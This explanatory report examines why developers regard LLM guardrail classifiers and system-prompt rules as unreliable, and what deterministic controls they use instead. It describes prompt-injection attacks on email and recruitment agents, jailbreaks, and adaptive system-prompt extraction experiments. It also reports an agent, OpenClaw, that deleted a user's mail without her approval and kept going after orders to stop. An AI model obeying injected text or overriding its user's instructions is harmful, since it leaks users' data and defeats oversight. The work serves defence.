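# Why developers often regard LLM guardrails as unreliable, and what they rely on instead

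## What is an LLM guardrail, and what is it meant to stop?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and email assistants on these models, which sometimes produce unwanted output such as abusive text, private data or a command that deletes the wrong files. A *guardrail* is any check around a language model that screens its input, its output or the actions it attempts. Some guardrails are separate programs that inspect text and block it. Others are only written rules that the developer adds to the model's instructions.

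People use the word "guardrail" differently. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against misuse, uses it only for external mechanisms that return a verdict of allow or block. Red Hat, a software company that sells AI products, also includes controls that redact text or ask for confirmation, and even the permissions on an assistant's tools. A claim that guardrails are unreliable is plausible for a classifier but odd for a file permission, so it helps to know which one the speaker means.

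### One sequence of text

A model receives the developer's instructions and the user's question together, in a single string of tokens, the word fragments that a model works on. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a popular library for running open models, explains how that string is built. The programmer supplies a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person's words, and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. A template turns the list into the string, adding special marker tokens to show where each message begins and whose it is. The model then replies by continuing the string.

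The *system prompt*, which contains the developer's standing instructions, usually comes first in the string given to the model. Whatever the application fetches goes into the same string. For example, when a user asks for a summary of a web page, the application combines the page's text with the user's request and gives both to the model (Microsoft, 2025). Markers in the string are useful hints about who wrote each part, but current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The lack of a boundary is also the underlying problem with security rules that exist only as text.

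### Following one request through an email assistant

An email assistant that can read, summarise and send a user's mail is an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools. The model produces only text, but that text can include a *tool call*, which is a request in an agreed format, such as "send this message to this address". Ordinary code around the model then carries out the request.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, built almost exactly this system for a public attack contest. It had a simulated mailbox, a simulated user who asked for summaries or asked about a topic, and a model with a tool for sending email. Contestants played strangers who could only send email to the mailbox. To win, a contestant's email had to reach the model, get past the defences and make the model send a message the user had never asked for, with the right recipient and content. In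 the hardest version, that message had to contain a profit forecast from a different email. The contest drew 839 participants and 461,640 attempts.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise this morning's mail and tell Maria that Thursday works. One of the new messages is from a stranger and contains an instruction to send the latest profit forecast to an outside address. Developers can place guardrails at five points in this process.

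An input classifier checks the user's message before it reaches the model. A *guardrail classifier* is a model that labels a text or an action as allowed or not allowed, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. This one screens for abusive requests and for attempts to make the model break its rules. The request about Maria is innocent, so it passes.

The application now puts the system prompt in front. In it, the developer has written that the contents of emails are material to summarise and never orders to follow. This is a *system-prompt defence*, a security rule written into the system prompt in the hope that the model will obey it. The model that the stranger wants to fool has to apply the rule itself, because no separate program does.

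Next the model calls its mail-reading tool, which returns the morning's messages. A check on fetched content scans them for text that looks like instructions to a model. If it flags the stranger's message, the application can drop it. Otherwise, the application adds the message to the same string as the system prompt and the user's request.

The model then makes a tool call to send a message to Maria and, if the stranger's text has worked, another to send one to the outside address. A check on the tool call compares each action with what the user wanted. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the manual for one such check, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the model looks it up but also tries to wire money to an unknown recipient. The check stops the transfer because it has nothing to do with the weather. Sending the forecast to a stranger is a similar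 case. A forged change to Maria's address would be harder to catch, since the user did ask for a message to Maria.

Finally, an output classifier scans the summary for abusive language or private data before the user sees it. Any email that passed the tool-call check has already been sent by then.

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a page in the manual for its guardrail library, describes checks on input and output as the most common. In the example, neither runs between the stranger's paragraph and the outgoing mail. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, can also scan tool calls and what the tools return, though both features are still previews in 2026. A guardrail that a developer assigns to an agent replaces the one on the underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail covers only input and output, its tool calls are not scanned.

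### Guardrail tools in use in 2026

Developers seldom write these checks from nothing. Five of the tools on offer are:

- LlamaFirewall, an open-source framework from Meta. Its parts, as Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe them, are PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that scans prompts and fetched text for known styles of attack; AlignmentCheck, which has a larger model read the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed; and CodeShield, which scans the code that an agent writes for security flaws.
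- NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library, which puts "rails" on user input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and output. It also comes with OpenShift AI, a platform for running models, as Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains.
- Guardrails AI, a Python framework that Guardrails AI's *What is Guardrails?* presents as a way to combine small "validators" into checks on input and output. The company's public hub, Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub*, lists 65 of them, each for one risk, such as banned words, toxic language or the mention of a competitor.
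- OpenAI Guardrails, whose built-in checks cover jailbreaks, personal data, links and off-topic requests, among other things, in OpenAI's list. Most of them run on input or output; the injection check runs before and after each tool call.
- Azure Prompt Shields, Microsoft's classifier for attacks that a user types and for attacks in documents, emails or web pages.

Microsoft sells Prompt Shields as part of a cloud service, OpenAI sells access to the models that run its checks, and Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products. Their descriptions are good evidence of what the tools inspect but weaker evidence of how well the tools work, because each company has a stake in its own tool.

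### Forbidden content, hijacking and plain mistakes

Developers point these tools at three problems that have less in common than the shared name suggests.

One thing guardrails are meant to stop is forbidden content: abuse, instructions for a crime, or a topic that the company wants its chatbot to avoid. Any adversary in this case is the user. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its makers meant it to refuse. *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, Ho's article for Microsoft, gives the example of a customer service tool that somebody coaxes into making offensive remarks. Because the harm is in the words, a text classifier at least examines the source of the harm.

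In hijacking, by contrast, hostile instructions make a model act against its developer or user. This is called *prompt injection*, and it is *indirect* when the instructions arrive in content the model reads, such as a web page or the stranger's message to the email assistant. The user is the victim and has typed nothing wrong. A classifier for abusive language would not flag a polite email with a profit figure in it, because the harm lies in who receives it. Published test scores can blur the distinction between the two problems. Chennabasappa and colleagues, for example, use "jailbreak" for a style of attack phrasing, even when it appears in a third party's document. A good score for "jailbreak detection" may therefore refer to either problem, and a good score on one is not a reliable guide to performance on the other.

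Guardrails are also meant to stop harmful mistakes that nobody asked for. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she ordered it twice to stop and then ran to the computer to kill the process. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during "compaction", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a large mailbox fills that space, the software compresses what came earlier. Her order to wait was ordinary text, so it could be compressed with the rest.

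That case involved no attacker and no forbidden content, so a detector for either would have had nothing to find. The same is true of a coding example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, in which an agent copies a database query from a popular web post. The post isn't malicious, but the query is insecure, so the new program has the same vulnerability. PromptGuard correctly raises no alert. CodeShield catches the flaw because it examines the code itself, regardless of anyone's intentions.

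### Why a failure costs more in an agent

When a guardrail fails in a chatbot without tools, the result is usually bad text, and the person who sees it is normally the person who provoked it. This can embarrass a company, and it is worse if the system prompt contains secrets or the text is dangerous in itself. A chatbot without tools can still leak data if its chat window loads images from the web. Microsoft describes attacks in which a hijacked model's answer includes an image link with the user's data in the address, and the browser sends the data when it tries to fetch the picture.

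The harm an attacker can do through an agent depends on the agent's tools. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For the email assistant, that means reading the whole mailbox and writing to anyone in the user's name. Microsoft points out that a phishing message sent this way would pass the standard checks against forged senders, because it comes from the user's real account. The danger also exists outside contests. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files. Through this flaw, one crafted email could extract data without a click from the recipient. The attack evaded defences including Microsoft's injection classifier.

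Microsoft's set-up guide for agents reflects this difference. If a developer answers that an agent can send emails or modify records, they get additional checks on whether the agent's actions fit the task.

### Misses, false alarms and guarantees

A guardrail classifier can let an attack through, which is a *miss*, or block something harmless, which is a *false alarm*. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs or actions that a guardrail blocks. If the classifier scores each text and blocks those that score at or above a threshold, raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The sample configuration for OpenAI's injection check sets the threshold at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

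A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. Chennabasappa and colleagues compared the larger version of PromptGuard 2 with its predecessor on a private English test set. On a standard measure of how well a classifier separates attacks from harmless text across all thresholds, the predecessor scored slightly higher, at 0.987 out of 1 against 0.98. But with the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 1%, the new version caught 97.5% of the attacks and the predecessor caught 21.2%.

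An attack can get past a guardrail and still fail. In the formal account by Wang and colleagues, a jailbreak succeeds only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model also produces the harmful answer. The *attack success rate* measures how often attackers get the result they intended, either per attempt or per scenario. If a stranger sends the email assistant a hundred different messages and one works, the rate is 1% by attempt and 100% by scenario. The second figure matters more to the owner of the mailbox. Real attackers also learn from failure, and when they change an attack in response to the defence it faces, it is called an *adaptive attack*.

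More basically, defences differ in whether they work every time. A *probabilistic control* works only most of the time because it depends on a model's judgement. A *deterministic control* uses ordinary code or the operating system to apply the same rule whatever the model was told. Microsoft classes both system prompts and its own Prompt Shields as probabilistic, and attributes the uncertainty to randomness in the system, such as in how a model picks its next token. Randomness is only part of the cause, because a classifier that always gives the same text the same score can still be wrong about texts that nobody can list in advance, which makes it a probabilistic control too.

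Ordinary code can't guarantee anything about meaning either. A filter for a known attack phrase always catches that phrase, but an attacker can reword it, which is why David C warns against lists of forbidden wording. Code gives firm guarantees about things it can check exactly, such as an address, a file path or a number of messages.

Several such limits could apply to the email assistant. *Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its task needs, so an assistant that only summarises mail would have no permission to send or delete it. An *egress control* restricts where data can go when it leaves a system, and could confine outgoing messages to the company's own addresses. A *policy engine* is ordinary software that checks each tool call against written rules before it runs, and could refuse to delete more than ten messages at a time. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment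 that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach, and it matters most for agents that run code. These limits can also block useful work. For example, an assistant that can only email company addresses can't reply to customers.

Developers can combine both sorts of control. *Defence in depth* means using several different defences so that one failure does not become a breach. Microsoft recommends it in its guidance on indirect prompt injection, and tells developers to design their systems expecting some attacks to succeed.

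## How common is the distrust, and which safeguards do developers build?

No representative survey appears to have asked developers whether they trust guardrail classifiers, so the percentage who distrust them is unknown. Such a survey would have to ask about offensive chatbot replies and hijacked agents separately, because a developer could sensibly trust a classifier to catch insults but not to protect an agent that has access to a mailbox. The available evidence consists of public argument, including official advice, and a few studies of what teams build. Published opinions mostly agree that a guardrail classifier should not be the main defence for an agent. The studies of practice are harder to interpret, because developers also choose safeguards for reasons other than distrust of classifiers.

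### Willison's argument against more AI

Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django web framework, coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. Later that month, in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) criticised three popular fixes: a classifier on the incoming text, a classifier on the output, and a reworded prompt that puts the developer's instructions last. He wrote that it is easy to show each fix working on an example, and often just as easy to find an attack that beats it. His favourite attack included a second message addressed to the detector.

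His main comparison is with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form and careless code runs them. Web developers can prevent this completely by passing the typed text to the database in a way that stops it from being treated as a command. If a programmer forgets to do this, the fix is well known. A developer who finds a hole in a classifier can retrain it or add another model, but still can't tell how many holes are left. Willison therefore considers a defence that works 99% of the time no good for security, since attackers will look for the remaining 1% and share it.

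He also expected filters to obstruct honest users. Early web forums tried to stop malicious code by deleting anything that looked like an HTML tag, which left users unable to discuss HTML. A translation service with an injection filter would have the same trouble with his own article, because it quotes an attack.

The 99% argument holds only when the attacker can keep trying and a single success does real damage. Willison accepts this. He saw little harm in a user typing something malicious and privately getting a strange answer, and he allowed that a 95% effective defence might be good enough for some applications. About 14 months after coining the term "prompt injection", he separated moderation from security on the same grounds in RedMonk's interview *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. He said a dangerous recipe from a chatbot mostly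 embarrasses the company, but an assistant that forwards its owner's password-reset messages to a stranger has given away private data.

So his distrust is about guardrails as a security boundary around private data and tools. He said he would trust only an enforced separation between instructions and untrusted text. In an August 2024 update, he added that system prompts, which at first seem to provide this separation, had not proved completely reliable.

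### Schulhoff's argument, and what he sells

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a prompt-injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he goes further than Willison and concludes that guardrails don't work and probably make their buyers overconfident. He uses "guardrail" to mean only a classifier, though, and recommends sandboxes and data permissions.

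The main difficulty in testing a guardrail is choosing which attacks to include. He argues that vendors usually test on a fixed set of prompts that people wrote to beat other models, which makes the guardrail look stronger than it is. He cites his own work with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which adaptive attacks broke defences with good reported scores. He also makes a much weaker argument that nobody could test a claim to catch 99% of possible prompts, because by his estimate their number is a one followed by a million zeros. But people can estimate error rates from samples, and nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that no attacker would send.

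Schulhoff also says that guardrails fail to discourage attackers. In his live contests, people took a bit longer to get through but didn't give up. But contestants have signed up to break something, while a criminal with many possible victims might move on to an easier one. He offers no measurement of overconfidence. Instead, he gives what he calls a somewhat speculative account of a security chief who sees an alarming demonstration and buys a guardrail from the company that gave it.

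He tells most companies that they don't need this kind of guardrail. A chatbot with no tools can only produce text that its user could get from another model. An assistant that looks up customer records needs correct permissions on those records, and an agent that runs code needs a sandbox. He worries most about an agent that reads emails from strangers and can also send mail. He sees some use for very narrow guardrails, such as one that keeps a bot from discussing competitors. However, his advice on chatbots is too quick, because he asks whether offensive output would make the company look bad but never answers the question.

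The essay ends with advertisements for Schulhoff's courses on attacking AI systems, a certification exam and private red-teaming (paid attempts to break a client's system). These compete for the same budgets as guardrails and automated red-teaming, the two products he attacks. He also retracted part of the essay in February 2026, adding a note that he had mischaracterised CaMeL, a design that restricts what an agent can do, and that the attack he had described does not work against it. None of this undermines his point about fixed test sets, which other researchers can check, but he has a financial interest in his verdict on the whole industry.

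### What official bodies advise

Government advice takes a similar position. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that people can trick into using its special access to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but David C argues that they can't fix it in a language model, and that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully mitigated. He therefore wants designers to focus more on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

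He sees some value in probabilistic measures. He writes that marking outside content as data can make an attack harder and that some products reduce the risk, but he warns about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. His claim is milder than Schulhoff's and is compatible with using a classifier as an extra layer.

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance it had written with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of its examples, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write anywhere on a company's machines. An insider asks it to apply a security patch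 and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The wording of the request doesn't look like an attack, so limiting the agent's permissions is a better safeguard than filtering for hostile text.

The agencies also list ways ordinary controls can fail. A list of approved actions can be out of date, and a system that checks an agent's permissions only at start-up may keep acting on a decision that should have expired. The agencies do not expect organisations to get everything right. TinyFish, an AI agent company, quotes the guidance as putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature.

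The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks. Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row in its new list for language-model applications, released in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, describes the same approach in the project's announcement, OWASP (2026).

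The ranking partly measures opinion. Practitioners' votes made up about 75% of the weighting and data on 7,714 incidents made up the rest, Cyber Security News reported. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That could be true, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried. The ranking is good evidence that security practitioners worry about hijacking, but not of what they think of classifiers as a remedy.

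These bodies are also less independent of one another, and of the market, than their number suggests. David C's employer is one of the six agencies behind the joint guidance. Companies that sell AI security sponsor OWASP's project, and Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company. Still, the agencies don't sell guardrails or sandboxes, and they agree with the critics on the main point.

### What 157 open-source agents contain

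The best evidence of which safeguards developers build comes from their code. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Reviewers read each project's code, settings, documentation and tests, and noted what an agent could do and which safeguards applied. They grouped the safeguards into six families, and the table gives one count for each. Each denominator is the number of projects in which the reviewers saw the risk named in the middle column.

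| Safeguard | Risk it addresses | Projects with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation before an action | Effects outside the project, over a network | 143 of 156 (91.7%) |
| Sandboxing or other isolation | Access to files outside the workspace | 107 of 153 (69.9%) |
| Permission and policy rules | Leaked passwords and keys | 102 of 155 (65.8%) |
| Secret handling, such as removing keys from logs | Leaked passwords and keys | 99 of 155 (63.9%) |
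| Explicit registration of plugins | Plugins that give the agent new powers | 105 of 144 (72.9%) |
| Limits on websites and browser data | Misuse of a signed-in browser | 87 of 119 (73.1%) |

Guardrail classifiers are not among the six categories. The reviewers built the categories from what they found rather than from a fixed list, so classifiers would probably have had their own category if they had turned up in most projects. Some projects may still use them. The reviewers may have counted some classifiers under another category, and a company that hosts a model can run a classifier on its own servers, where nobody reading the project's code would see it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such controls.

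The "approval" family also includes checks that don't ask a person to click "yes". Cherry Studio, a desktop assistant, is in this family partly because other programs must present an access token before they can use sensitive functions. The figure of 143 therefore overstates how many projects ask a human about each risky action, and those prompts protect less when people pay little attention to them.

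The counts include any safeguard present in the code, whether or not it works. A project can guard one route to an action and leave another open. In hexstrike-ai, anyone who could reach a certain interface could run commands on the host machine without logging in, and the reviewers found no sandbox for those commands. Of the 157 projects, 152 offered several routes to similar powers, so this kind of gap is a general concern.

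Developers seldom test for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. Dai and colleagues found such tests in only 8 of the projects they studied (5.1%), while 137 had ordinary software tests and 95 had security or safety tests. The security tests often check a deterministic rule. For example, the developers of browser-use, a tool that lets a model operate a web browser, test that the agent cannot open a forbidden domain. Teams may focus on such rules because they expect the model to be fooled, or they may never have thought about prompt injection. The code alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

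The sample dates from May 2026, and 72 of its 157 projects are coding assistants or automate software engineering. Sandboxes and file permissions are natural choices for agents that run commands, so a sample of customer service bots might have shown quite different safeguards.

### How production teams limit autonomy

Companies rarely publish the code of the agents they run, so researchers have to ask developers about it. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main survey figures come from 86 systems in production or pilot use, though some questions got fewer answers because all were optional.

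Developers limit how much most of these agents can do on their own. Of the 60 systems for which Pan and colleagues had an answer, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, developers had set the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't choose a different goal. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan, in a sandbox with strict automated checks.

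Developers in the interviews also limit what their agents can access. One team's agent for investigating outages can read production systems and write a bug report, but an engineer has to make the repair. The team also puts a layer of software between the agent and those systems, so the agent can use only the functions that layer offers. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it. Several teams run their agents' changes in a sandbox and check them against rules before anything reaches the live system.

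These practices resemble the official advice, but the motive was mostly different. The teams told Pan and colleagues that they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and that security was largely a by-product of designs such as read-only access. A team could arrive at the same design without ever considering a guardrail classifier, let alone trying one and losing faith in it.

The teams still used prompts to keep agents within bounds, alongside firmer limits on the agents' tools. The longest system prompts, some of more than 10,000 tokens, typically belonged to customer-facing agents that needed extensive guardrails.

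Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They studied only systems that had reached at least the pilot stage. They caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Products and users that don't fit the pattern

Some commercial products, however, have documentation that describes guardrails but no containment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers the public documentation of 30 deployed agents and counts limits on tools as guardrails too. The documentation describes a sandbox or similar isolation for nine agents, defences against prompt injection for seven, and no guardrails at all for nine. For seven of the 13 enterprise agents, it describes how customers can set up guardrails but doesn't mention sandboxing or containment, though vendors may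 isolate their agents without saying so.

Some teams do use guardrail classifiers in production. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a model that approves or blocks each message in an agent's production traffic. In a test of five configurations, the guardrail wrongly approved between 20 and 488 of the 996 messages it should have blocked, so its error rate depends heavily on the set-up. Its use in production is evidence that one team found it worth running, but not that the team relies on it alone.

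What people recommend can also differ from what they do. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff who watch company networks for attacks and use language models in that work. Nearly all proposed letting the model look up documents as a remedy for invented answers, but only one reported doing it. Participants who recommended running models on the company's own machines to prevent leaks were using commercial cloud models. These participants use AI tools rather than develop agents, and the safeguards are not guardrail classifiers, but the gap is a reason not to infer what people do from their opinions.

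*SideKernel* (2026), a paper that presents a new sandbox for coding agents, includes a small survey that found the same reluctance about sandboxing, which critics of guardrails recommend. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 currently ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 never had. A third of the 68 worked in cybersecurity, so one would expect the group to be more careful than most. Of the 7 who had stopped, 6 said the security benefit was not worth the effort, as did 9 of the 35 who had never started. Another 7 of those 35 said their coding agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient.

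## Why can a system prompt not enforce a rule?

A rule in the system prompt works only by influencing what the model writes next, and everything else the model reads influences that too. Such a rule often works, and the developer only has to write one sentence, which is much easier than setting up a sandbox.

### What a written rule does inside the model

To produce each token of its reply, the email assistant's model calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. That text includes the rule that emails are never orders to follow, the user's request and the stranger's message. The rule lowers the probability of a tool call that sends the profit forecast to the stranger, but the stranger's message may raise it again.

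The markers around the system prompt matter because AI companies train their models to give priority to the text after the system marker. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make replies that follow the developer's rule more probable on the training examples, and this usually carries over to similar conversations. Nobody can check that it carries over to all of them, and an attacker can search for the exceptions. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, doesn't even have a separate system role. Its template joins the developer's text to the user's turn, as Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues point out in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026).

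### Where the comparison with a database query ends

SQL injection, the older attack that Willison compared with prompt injection, has a fix that shows what a real boundary looks like. Atomic Object's *Your AI “Guardrails” Are Just Suggestions*, an article from a software consultancy, uses the example of a form that looks up a student by name. Careless code pastes the typed name into the text of a database command, so a "name" that contains a command of its own can delete the whole table. In a *parameterised query*, the programmer writes the command with a placeholder:

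`SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = ?`

The database receives the name separately and uses it only as a value to look for. If somebody types a command, the database searches for a student with that command as a name and finds none.

A language model has no placeholder of this kind. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score job applicants. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it. The developer can put the CV in a separate message, but the template still joins it with the developer's instructions into one string.

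A second input channel would not fully solve the problem either. A database can find a name without understanding it, but the model has to understand the CV to score it, so the applicant's words must affect the answer. The developer wants the model to consider the line about ten years' experience and ignore the line about approving the application, but both are ordinary English. Sometimes a user wants the model to follow instructions in a document, such as the installation steps for a program. Some agent designs stop untrusted text from influencing which tools are used, but they do it with code outside the model.

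### Warnings and markers

Developers have tried to strengthen the system prompt by adding text, such as warnings. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions from different sources. All three authors work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. When a user directly asked the model to break a plainly stated system rule, the models followed the rule 78.3% of the time on average. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%.

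Warnings helped less when the conflicting instruction arrived in a tool's output, such as a web page or an email. On average, the models resisted it in 63.4% of cases with no warning, 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one. The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both resisted in about 31% of cases with no warning, but the detailed warning raised Grok's rate to 88.9% and Nova's only to 35.2%. A developer therefore can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another.

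Another approach is to mark the untrusted text. The application puts each email between delimiters, such as a pair of tags, and the system prompt states that anything between them is data. This helps the model distinguish data from instructions, but the tags are still text, so an attacker can write something that looks like the end of the data. McCauley and colleagues found that average resistance was 75.4% when the hostile instruction simply followed the legitimate content, and 69.6% when it came with formatting that resembled a boundary. Code can remove fake tags, but it can't recognise every passage that a model might mistake for a change of speaker.

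Developers can also repeat their instructions after the untrusted text, which is called a *sandwich defence*. In *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) found that this made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. The trade-off was worse for a version of the model that they had already trained to resist conflicting instructions.

### Training models to rank their instructions

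That training teaches the model an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of instructions by source. OpenAI's version puts the system message first, then the developer's message, the user's message and the output of tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with everything above it. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model should refuse a user who asks for it. But it should agree to a user's request for a reply in French if nothing above forbids that.

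Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts. Each exercise contained a simple high-ranking rule, such as a banned word. A second model wrote a lower-ranked message intended to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tried it out and revised it. A short Python program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini had kept the rule, and the training rewarded it if it had. Using a program was sensible because models are unreliable judges of such conflicts. According to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), models that serve as judges often prefer answers that follow the user and violate the system prompt. On a set of examples with many such conflicts, most of these judges did worse than random guessing.

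The training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness to a fixed set of prompt injections from 44% to 100%. Guo and colleagues then hired 127 people to attack the models. The attackers could refine their attacks and earned a bounty for successes. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. With a second check on the output, the figure was 7.1%. Only 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained model worked, but the attackers made about 52 attempts per task. The fixed injections and the human attacks tested different tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the human test is a better guide to what happens when an attacker can keep trying.

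The training also made the model slightly worse to talk to. On a private set of realistic questions, its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

### How often models keep to the ranking

Other tests show that some models have learned the ranking much better than others. Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "reply in JSON" (a data format) and "reply in plain prose", and used a program to check which one the model followed. When given only one instruction, all eight open models they tested followed it at least 94% of the time. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other came from the user, the models followed the one in the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time. Three models followed that instruction less often than in a control test where both instructions came from the user.

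Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, but a simple classifier could predict which side would win from the model's internal activity just before the reply. It was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and how the prompts were phrased. When the researchers directly altered this activity on four of the conflicts, the model followed the system prompt 53.0% of the time, up from 13.2%. So the model had some internal representation of the conflict, but usually resolved it in the user's favour.

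These are mostly small models, and the instructions concern format and style rather than security. Larger commercial models do much better. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed the ranking in 98.3% of conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and in 97.2% of conflicts between the user and a tool's output. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%. Qwen 3 235B did much worse, at 60.4% and 5.4%. The averages for all 32 configurations were 84.6% and 69.6%.

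A perfect score here is not a guarantee, because the test used texts that were not revised when they failed. The averages also depend on the type of rule. Models mostly stayed on permitted topics, but when the system prompt forbade all tool calls and the user's request needed one, they obeyed the ban only 53.2% of the time.

### Nine defences against an attacker that learns

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tests how long written rules last under sustained attack. The researchers are from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells security testing. The paper recommends Swept AI's services.

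The researchers put three secrets, such as an access token, into the system prompt of a chatbot. An attacking program sent ten messages per round, kept the most successful ones and rewrote them for the next round. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. A scoring program checked each reply for the secrets, the chatbot's name and phrases from the prompt. The attacker won if a reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1, the score for revealing all three secrets. In total, the researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups.

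| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Attacker won in round 9 |
| Pattern list and classifier on the input | Attacker won in round 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | Attacker won in round 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | Attacker won in round 84 |
| Priority labels on instructions | Attacker won in round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Attacker won in round 277 |
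| All defences except the output filter | Fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but no secret |
| Output filter alone | No leak in 500 rounds |
| All defences together | No leak in 500 rounds |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two set-ups that used it, though they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000. They conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. That is fair for the individual defences, each of which leaked most or all of the secrets, but the combination without the output filter leaked only harmless fragments in 500 rounds. Several weak defences may therefore be worth combining, even though none offers a guarantee.

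The table's ranking of the individual defences is less certain than it looks. The researchers appear to have run the long test only once for each of the five defences that failed, so the difference between lasting 49 rounds and 84 may be luck. The "priority labels" were only words in the prompt, so their result doesn't show how models trained on an instruction hierarchy would perform. The finding that short tests are misleading is more reliable, because none of these five defences failed completely in the first 25 rounds.

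The output filter's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text from the prompt. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it into code, both would have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. A known secret is also unusually easy to filter, because the developer can give the program the exact string to look for. Nobody can list every piece of bad medical advice or every sentence that might reveal a customer's illness. And the developer can usually keep a password out of the prompt altogether by having ordinary code hold it and use it on the model's behalf, so that the model cannot reveal it.

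### "Show users only their own records"

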